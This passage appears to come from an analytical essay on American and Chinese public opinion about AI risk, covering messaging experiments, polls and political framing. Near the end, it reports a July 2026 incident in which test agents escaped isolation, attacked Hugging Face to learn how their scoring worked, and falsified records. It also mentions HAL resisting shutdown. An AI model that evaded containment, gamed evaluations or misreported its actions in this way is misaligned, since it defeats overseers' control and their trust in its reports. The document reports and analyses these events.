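Chinese experts also use the shared-danger frame. In February 2025 a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an international summit in Paris. The association focuses on catastrophic risks and the need for countries to coordinate. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

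Singer and colleagues think these experts are genuinely worried. But the association mainly represents China abroad, and it did not test Chinese models or impose safety requirements on Chinese companies. The government probably supported it largely to gain a place in international discussions, while its immediate priority at home was economic growth. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

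The association can still help foreigners who want cooperation, because it gives worried Chinese scientists more influence and an official reason to talk to their counterparts. Singer and colleagues also see signs that the group may have influenced Xi's thinking. But a speech in Paris about shared danger is weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept at home.

Ordinary Chinese people appear much less worried about AI than Americans. Wang cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She warns against treating these answers as freely given public consent. After the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People can discuss fraud and job losses, especially as matters of responsible governance, but independent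 groups cannot turn those worries into political pressure.

Censorship makes the polls harder to interpret, but it doesn't prove that Chinese people secretly share American fears. Many may just find AI useful. Researchers could compare how Chinese readers respond to warnings about job losses, war and loss of control, but they would have to protect the readers' anonymity and avoid texts that the authorities might punish them for discussing.

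The two governments may also mean different things by "AI safety". In China, Wang explains, the term includes ideological control and the security of the Communist Party's rule. American and Chinese diplomats could therefore both promise to make AI safe, with the Americans thinking of systems that escape human control and the Chinese also thinking of chatbots that discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The shared-danger frame works best when both sides can name the danger precisely.

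### Guardrails and rivalry in November 2026

By autumn 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments were presenting AI as both a shared danger and a race. They had held their first dialogue on AI by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At that month's White House summit, Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But the economist García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that "neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down".

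Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet Trump also said, without giving details, that the two countries had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

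The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. He said this had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Days earlier, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

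Bessent's position is coherent. Each country has its own reasons to keep its generals in charge of its weapons, so this promise requires much less trust than a joint slowdown in AI research. But the promise covers only a small part of the danger, since a company could lose control of a civilian system even if both armies kept the agreement. The promise was also vague. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

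## Party, religion and moral values

How much voters care about staying ahead of China depends partly on their party. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about whether to slow down to reduce that risk if the US might fall behind, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

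Two lines of research predict how people's values affect their response to arguments for caution about advanced AI. Research on moral reframing suggests that advocates can persuade opponents by arguing from values the opponents already hold. Cultural cognition is the tendency to judge the facts about a risk in line with one's view of how society should work. Research on it suggests that giving everyone the same balanced information can make people disagree more.

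### Arguing from the other side's values

The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer ran experiments on moral reframing (Stanford News, 2015). They based these on the theory that liberals give more weight to care and fairness, and conservatives to loyalty, authority and purity.

To see how people argue without guidance, Feinberg and Willer first asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences that would convince conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, and offered successful writers a chance to win $50. Even so, 74% of the arguments appealed to liberal values and only 9% to conservative ones. About a third attacked conservative values, for example by telling readers their religion should play no part in the law. Conservatives did much the same when they tried to persuade liberals to make English the official language.

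In later experiments, each participant read one of two articles in favour of the same policy. The table shows, on a five-point scale, how much more people who usually oppose that policy supported it after reading the reframed article than after reading the other one.

| Policy and audience | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Extra support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Obama's health care law, conservatives | Fairness: health coverage is a right | Purity: uninsured people mean more infection and disease | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
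| High military spending, liberals | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | 0.58 | 0.18 to 0.98 |

The reframed article may have done better only because the usual one annoyed people. The marriage experiment tested this with a third group, who read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the loyalty article supported same-sex marriage 0.52 points more than the skiing group did, although the interval ran from 0.02 to 1.02.

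The "conservatives" in these results were not very conservative. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of their sample's average. In the health care experiment, that person scored about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, so the results provide little evidence about people on the far right.

In a later review, Feinberg and Willer found that moral reframing had worked on many divisive subjects, including economic inequality and environmental protection. Why it works is less certain. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, suggests that the evidence for moral differences between cultures may be weak, and if so, it would be puzzling that reframing seems to work. Campaigners can use reframing without knowing why it works, but they will find it harder to predict which new messages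 will succeed.

Changing a few words is probably not enough. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers replaced words in liberal news headlines with synonyms, and conservatives trusted the headlines no more than before. When the researchers reframed the issue, conservatives found the headlines less biased and more trustworthy, and liberals did not like them any less. The study measured trust in headlines rather than support for a policy.

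An advocate might want a law that requires independent tests of advanced AI systems before release. The advocate could argue from fairness that companies should not make the profits while everyone else bears the risk, or from loyalty that American companies owe their country proof that nobody can turn their products against it. The theory of moral reframing predicts that the loyalty argument would do better with conservatives.

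The gain might be smaller than in Feinberg and Willer's experiments, where the audience started out opposed, because most Republicans already want some rules for AI. Roniger's results suggest that those who resist regulation may already see the danger, so a message for them may need to defend the government's role rather than warn of the danger.

Some reframed arguments are also unpleasant. The purity article won support for health care by describing people without insurance as unclean and diseased, a description that an advocate for them might reasonably refuse to use.

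### The nanotechnology experiment

In December 2006 most Americans knew little about nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) used it to study how people form opinions about a new technology. *Nature Nanotechnology* published the results in its February 2009 issue.

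They surveyed 1,862 adults. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as toxic particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

Kahan and colleagues also sorted people by their values. Individualists want the state to leave people and markets alone, while communitarians put more weight on the needs of the group. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and egalitarians want to reduce them. Scores in the table run from 1 to 4, and higher scores mean a more favourable view of nanotechnology.

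| Group | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The information made hierarchical individualists more favourable and both groups of communitarians less favourable, though the average showed no effect. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* gives Kahan's explanation: individualists value commerce highly, and if people accepted that a technology was dangerous, that would justify restricting commerce, so individualists have a motive to doubt the danger. Egalitarians and communitarians are more suspicious of business, so they have a motive to believe the technology is dangerous.

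The effect was modest. Egalitarian communitarians started 0.08 points more favourable than hierarchical individualists and ended 0.24 points less favourable, a swing of 0.32 on a scale with a three-point range. Kahan and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the four groups who read the balanced text averaged only about 90 people each, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The study also gives reason to doubt that people will worry less about a technology once they understand it. Among people who had already heard at least some information about nanotechnology, 81% expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. But those who knew about it were also less worried about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which knowledge of nanotechnology can't explain. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) quotes Kahan as saying that pollsters had been "confusing cause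 with effect". People who like technology learn about it sooner. Field's survey of machine-learning researchers has the same problem separating cause from effect.

Cultural cognition predicts that more information about AI will divide people by their values, which only partly match party lines. The balanced text did not move Republicans and Democrats significantly apart, and hierarchical communitarians moved as far towards caution as egalitarian communitarians did. If AI follows the same pattern, people who value tradition and community could side with left-wing critics of business against libertarians. That would divide Republicans from each other more than from Democrats.

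Kahan and colleagues expected stronger polarisation outside the experiment, because people choose news that suits their politics. They also thought careful framing could let people with different values take in the same facts.

### Statements about AI with the names removed

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, included statements from both sides of this possible Republican split in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The survey used a national sample and larger samples from Michigan and five Republican-leaning states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. Voters rated five real statements, in random order, without being told who had made them.

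| Who made the statement | What it claims | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must "cultivate moral discernment" and show reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against "the working man" and installs "a rich and powerful elite" | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The country must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
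| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him, while only 18% disagreed with Altman.

The survey showed the sentences without names, so people could react only to the words, unless they recognised them. If the names had been shown, a Democrat might have rejected a sentence from Hawley that she would otherwise accept, and a Catholic might have accepted a sentence because the pope wrote it. The 60% is therefore no evidence that the pope himself persuades Americans. Researchers could test that by showing his name to a random half of the participants. If 60% agreed without the name and 66% with it, the name would add six points on average, perhaps because it led many Catholics to agree and a few others to disagree.

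The survey also provides little evidence about openly religious arguments. In the original message, which Il Cattolico reprints, the pope's sentence begins "The Church therefore calls". Toscano and Stone quote only what follows, which contains nothing distinctly religious.

The statements also differ in how much someone has to accept to agree with them. The pope asks developers to behave well, and Andreessen could agree to that without supporting any new law. Hawley accuses AI of undermining America, so his 44% may be the more useful figure for estimating how many voters will accept a harsh attack on the industry.

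### What voters said about candidates

Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment. Each participant heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state laws on AI (known as preemption), or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Participants said whether the candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

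Support for liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in other states. This matters because Republican leaders in Washington had twice tried to pass preemption, and Trump then ordered his advisers to propose a light national framework.

Random assignment makes the comparison between policies fair, but it doesn't make people better at predicting their own votes. Real voters also weigh a candidate's party, record and other views. Toscano and Stone caution that readers should take reports of vote-shifting "with a grain of salt". Their conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes goes too far, because they also report that Republicans in Democratic-leaning states favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

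The institute had campaigned against preemption before the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and note that some participants complained of a bias in favour of AI. Such complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who hate AI may think even a balanced question favours it. The questions about statements and candidates are easier to trust than the institute's political advice, since anyone can read what the participants rated.

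Toscano and Stone asked voters which harms should make an AI company liable. About 70% chose a chatbot talking a depressed teenager into suicide, and 69% chose an AI system going rogue and shutting down a power plant. Voters evidently don't dismiss loss of control when the example is concrete and the remedy is familiar, though a power plant shutdown is much easier to believe in than extinction.

### Definitions, metaphors and justice

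The FrameWorks Institute, which advises non-profit organisations on communication, tested messages from the other end of politics. It wanted people to see AI's biases as a matter of social justice and to support rules against them. Its main experiments, published in May 2026, surveyed 7,867 American adults from an opt-in online panel in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, and a control group read nothing.

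| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| Definition: AI finds patterns in large amounts of data but has no awareness | Early tests and group discussions showed less focus on AI as conscious |
| Explanation: people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results | 4–6% less agreement that AI doesn't need humans |
| Metaphor: AI "echoes" society's biases | No clear effect |
| Metaphor: AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people | 6.5% more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm |
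| Metaphor: AI "amplifies" society's biases | 4% less agreement that AI is unbiased |
| Value: justice for everyone, whatever their race or income | More agreement that biased AI harms poor communities and communities of colour |

These changes are small. If the control group averaged 60 on the 100-point scale, a 6.5% rise would be 3.9 points. Some of the changes may be due to chance. The FrameWorks Institute tested how 32 messages affected answers to five sets of questions. If it made all 160 comparisons and no message had any effect, about eight comparisons would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

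The experiments also asked about policy support, including support for a federal AI regulator, and about how important people thought the issue was. The published graphs show effects only on understanding, so they are not evidence that talking about echoes or justice increases support for a law. Participants in the institute's interviews did suggest more regulation after hearing that AI amplifies bias, but the interviews had no comparison group.

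The recommended definition poses a problem for campaigners against loss of control, because it can make people less worried about that risk. In interviews and group discussions, some people who had feared that AI could take over felt reassured when they heard that AI is not conscious. The FrameWorks Institute considers this a success, because it wants the public to think about how people design and use AI rather than about what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns."

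The reassurance is also misplaced, because a system can pursue a badly specified goal without being aware of anything. Advocates of both kinds of caution could instead say that people build AI and are responsible for it. This is true and does not imply that people will always be able to control it.

Almost all the longer messages in the second wave mentioned harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". According to the theory of moral reframing, this language should work better with liberals because it appeals to fairness and care. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) similarly predicted that Republicans would oppose rules for AI content that aim to reduce bias, because Republican leaders have presented such rules as ideological. About 40% of the FrameWorks participants leaned Republican, but the published graphs do not separate them from Democrats, so the graphs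 cannot be used to test whether the language works better with liberals.

### How religious, conservative and progressive advocates make the case

Pope Leo made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter that sets out Catholic teaching. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers during industrialisation. Signing it on that date frames AI as another upheaval in which the Church should protect ordinary people from the owners of new machines.

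In a message to AI developers in November 2025, Pope Leo XIV called innovation a possible way to take part in God's creation. Vatican News' *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* quotes his encyclical as saying that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) highlights his warnings that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, which people in the Bible tried to build up to heaven.

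The pope's main concern, unlike that of most secular warnings, is machines treating people as data. By his standards, that would be a disaster even if the machines made everyone rich. Believers can therefore accept the need for caution without having a view on when superintelligence will arrive. But religious language does not always support caution. Thiel, for example, uses the Antichrist to warn against strict regulation.

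Hawley appeals to class and country, arguing that AI threatens workers' liberty as well as their jobs and undermines American ideals. Toscano and Stone add an appeal to family, objecting to companies selling artificial friends to children and reporting one father's account that a chatbot turned his daughter against her family. They favour liability, which many conservatives may find easier to accept than a new agency because courts already hold companies responsible for dangerous products.

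Progressive advocates also attack concentrated power, but they usually describe the victims differently. The FrameWorks Institute suggests telling people that "a handful of powerful companies" control AI and that their systems harm minorities and the poor. Its August 2026 toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, applies this approach to campaigns on health, housing, education and work. In Britain, *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026) sets out a progressive think tank's plan for directing AI towards public value "before it's too late".

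Hawley's "rich and powerful elite" could be the people who run the powerful companies that the FrameWorks Institute describes. An advocate speaking to both conservatives and progressives could therefore describe the companies' power and let listeners think of the victims they care about most. The two groups may still disagree about remedies. A law requiring companies to test for racial bias could appeal to progressives but not conservatives, while liability for harm to children appeals to both.

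HumanXAI (2026) describes a declaration on AI. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations. The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it. The declaration shows that such leaders can agree on a text, but their followers may never have heard of it.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

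Whether Republicans and Democrats differ on AI depends on the question. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), almost equal shares of the two parties were more concerned than excited about AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the same research found a wide partisan gap in trust in the government to regulate it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, likewise found similar priorities between the parties but very different opinions of the president's policy.

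| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| Regulation should protect the public more than promote innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 80% | 73% |
| Trust the government to regulate AI effectively (Tech Brew, 2025) | 36% | 54% |
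| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 4% | 40% |

Republicans and Democrats have similar levels of concern about AI and fairly similar views on regulating it. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found a 12-point gap between the parties in support for formal government review of new models, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a national survey in which two-thirds of respondents thought the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between the parties. On many other issues, the parties differ by more than 65 points.

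The parties differ much more over whom they trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI. Democrats may still want strict rules but doubt that Trump's officials will write or enforce them.

Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies similarly in 2024, but that two years later Democrats were much more hostile and Republicans more favourable. The change followed the arrival of an administration that promotes AI and cuts regulation, which is consistent with voters taking cues from their party's leaders. However, the companies also changed their products and politics in those years.

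Voters have no clear preference between the parties on AI. In mid-September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

Republicans are not united behind the president on AI either. In the September survey, 77% of them approved of his work as a whole, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. A message that presents AI safety as resistance to Trump may please Democrats, who already want AI safety, but give undecided Republicans a reason to oppose it.

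## Warnings from AI leaders and real incidents

Republicans and Democrats differ most over whom they trust on AI, so the success of a warning may depend on who gives it. Some of the most prominent warnings of 2026 came from people who build AI. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

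### Admission or advertisement

When the head of an AI company says that its product might kill everyone, he appears to speak against his own interest, because this could bring stricter rules and frighten customers. Courts sometimes give extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, since people seldom make them unless they believe them. But the warning also implies that the product is very powerful, which may impress investors. Critics such as Hanna and Bender argue that talk of apocalypse also helps companies draw regulators' attention away from present harms.

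Psychologists who study source credibility distinguish a speaker's expertise from trustworthiness, meaning whether the speaker says what he believes. The heads of AI companies have seen systems that outsiders have not, so doubts about their warnings are mostly about trustworthiness. Psychologists usually predict that a warning is more persuasive when listeners think the speaker loses something by giving it.

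Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%. She thinks a company head would warn the public 60% of the time if the danger were real and 15% if it were not. A warning should then raise her estimate to 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 31%. If she thinks he would warn 60% of the time either way, because warnings are good for business, her estimate should stay at 10%.

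The speaker's proposal also affects how much he seems to be giving up. A company that stopped its own work would lose ground to its rivals, but a joint slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed would hold the rivals back too, so a suspicious listener could see self-interest even in a call for restraint. The researcher who resigned gave up a job, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as marketing, although former employees can have grievances.

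More Americans seem to think AI leaders' warnings are sincere than think they are marketing. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13–15 September. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

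Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean what they say and still don't trust them. Holding both views is reasonable, because someone who believes his product could kill everyone and keeps building it may be honest but also reckless or mistaken.

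Many people know too little about these leaders to judge them. In a January 2026 survey published by Tech Oversight (2026), 44% of respondents had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Among those with an opinion of Altman, slightly more disliked him than liked him. For many listeners, naming him may therefore add little to saying "the head of an AI company".

Earlier experiments provide little evidence about how much the speaker's motives matter. The sources that Brodeur and colleagues compared had no obvious interest in the message, and Toscano and Stone named no speakers. Researchers could test this directly with the one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman, Amodei and many academics signed in 2023. They could truthfully attribute it to a company head for one randomly assigned group and to an independent scientist for another.

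### What happened at Hugging Face

A speaker who can point to an actual event relies less on the audience trusting his forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. During the tests, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, though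 they recognised that this was outside their assignment. Some also falsified records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

The incident supports the second step of the case for special caution, because the agents pursued an aim nobody had intended. It is weaker evidence for the third step, that some failures would be irreversible. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and investigators could study what had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this as a problem people found while it was still manageable. Someone more worried could answer that far more capable agents might do permanent damage in the same few days. One of the investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it "might be the last one we get".

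Readers still have to take some of the account on trust. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential information, though METR says it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. Because there were over a thousand very long records, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

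METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. Even so, its account is harder to read as advertising than a company head's prediction, because outsiders investigated an attack on another company.

### The dial tests before and after the incident became widely known

Engagious compared leaders' warnings with this incident, but not in a controlled experiment. It ran dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August.

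In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Before the August tests, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

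The successful message had four steps:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face incident, in which AI escaped its restrictions, hacked others and deceived people.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI itself becoming a threat.
4. **Government action:** six specific measures, including federal tests for dangerous abilities, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

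Engagious had expected to start with current worries and use the credibility this earned to introduce the risk of catastrophe. That plan was sensible, since messages about extinction ranked last in Trippenbach and colleagues' 2025 survey. Engagious had not expected to need a real example in between. However, it did not test the same material in another order, so its results cannot show that the order matters.

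The comparison between July and August has other weaknesses. The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. Suppose each round included 20 conservatives. Even with random sampling, the share who found catastrophe plausible would have to differ by about 30 percentage points between rounds before chance became an unlikely explanation. Members of a focus group also hear each other, so one horrified participant can influence the rest. There was no control group, and a reaction during a session may not last.

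Engagious changed the script in several ways at once. It removed the three leaders, added the incident, and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the whole message more credible. The incident is the most likely cause of the change in responses on catastrophe, because it is directly relevant to that argument and participants reacted strongly to it. But the tests cannot show whether conservatives rejected the July argument because of the three men or would have rejected a prediction from anyone.

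The July groups also supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the Hugging Face story may have changed what people believed without adding much support for those measures. It could still make supporters care more or accept stricter rules, but Engagious reports no test of either.

After the August presentation, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. As in July, they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

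### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Four national polls followed within weeks. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another. The table also includes the other two, from Politico and Quinnipiac.

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
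|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
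| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) describes all of the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll as afraid, but nearly half were only "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

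When the same poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% still chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A campaigner who talks only about systems escaping control would not address the more common worry.

Most people wanted AI companies to slow down, though the polls differ on how much. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

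### Whether worry had risen

These figures are high, but they don't by themselves show a rise. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked before and after the incident whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Its March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,397 adults. The share who expected more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. The measured increase therefore came before the incident. However, the question concerns daily life, so people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their answer.

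Opinion about the speed of AI development had not clearly changed either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. In Pew's poll, 16% were unsure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. If Pew's unsure respondents had answered like the others, its figure would have been 75%.

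The averages may hide a change among Republicans. In a YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 66% of them thought AI was advancing too quickly, close to the 71% of Democrats. In a September AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats said it was developing too fast. By then, Trump had opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two polls used different samples and wording, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

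YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a 2023 survey of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives 43% for November 2023, and MarketingProfs reports 36% for a survey that ended in early December 2024. YouGov found that concern rose again during 2025, well before the Hugging Face attack. The 36% is not comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, because it is much easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than that it "will cause" extinction.

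Comparing the Politico poll with earlier ones has the same problem. In the poll Jain reported from just before the incident, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. In September, 37% called the risk almost certain or significant. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could call it significant without thinking it likely. Alarming headlines were not new either. Android Central reported in 2025 that most Americans in an October YouGov survey for Yahoo thought AI would one day destroy humanity, although 61% also thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence.

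### Why a rise would not show what caused it

Even if an identical question showed a ten-point rise between June and late September, researchers could not tell from that rise which of several events had changed people's minds. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and METR published its findings on 26 August. In September, the Anthropic researcher resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Musk and Altman backed him. The Politico pollsters began their interviews within days of Amodei's essay but two months after the attack.

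The incident could directly change the minds only of people who had heard of it. If 30% of adults had heard of it by September and it had changed the minds of one in five of them, it would account for six points of the ten-point rise in concern, and the other four would need another explanation. The 30% figure is hypothetical, but most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the incident in August, which suggests that news of it reached the public slowly.

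Polling the same question every week would help, because a jump in early August, before the September warnings, would suggest that the incident caused it. The two causes would still be hard to separate completely, because if the incident helped persuade company heads to call for a slowdown, part of the effect of their warnings is also due to the incident. A randomized experiment could assign people to read about the attack, read Amodei's warning, read both or read neither. That would show how each text affects readers, but not how much each changed national opinion in 2026.

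### Science fiction

Many people already have a picture of dangerous AI from films. In the August dial tests, the Hugging Face story led participants to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks its script may have encouraged this by comparing AI risk to science fiction. A familiar film can save a speaker a long explanation. In *2001*, for example, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, which illustrates the argument that an AI may resist being switched off.

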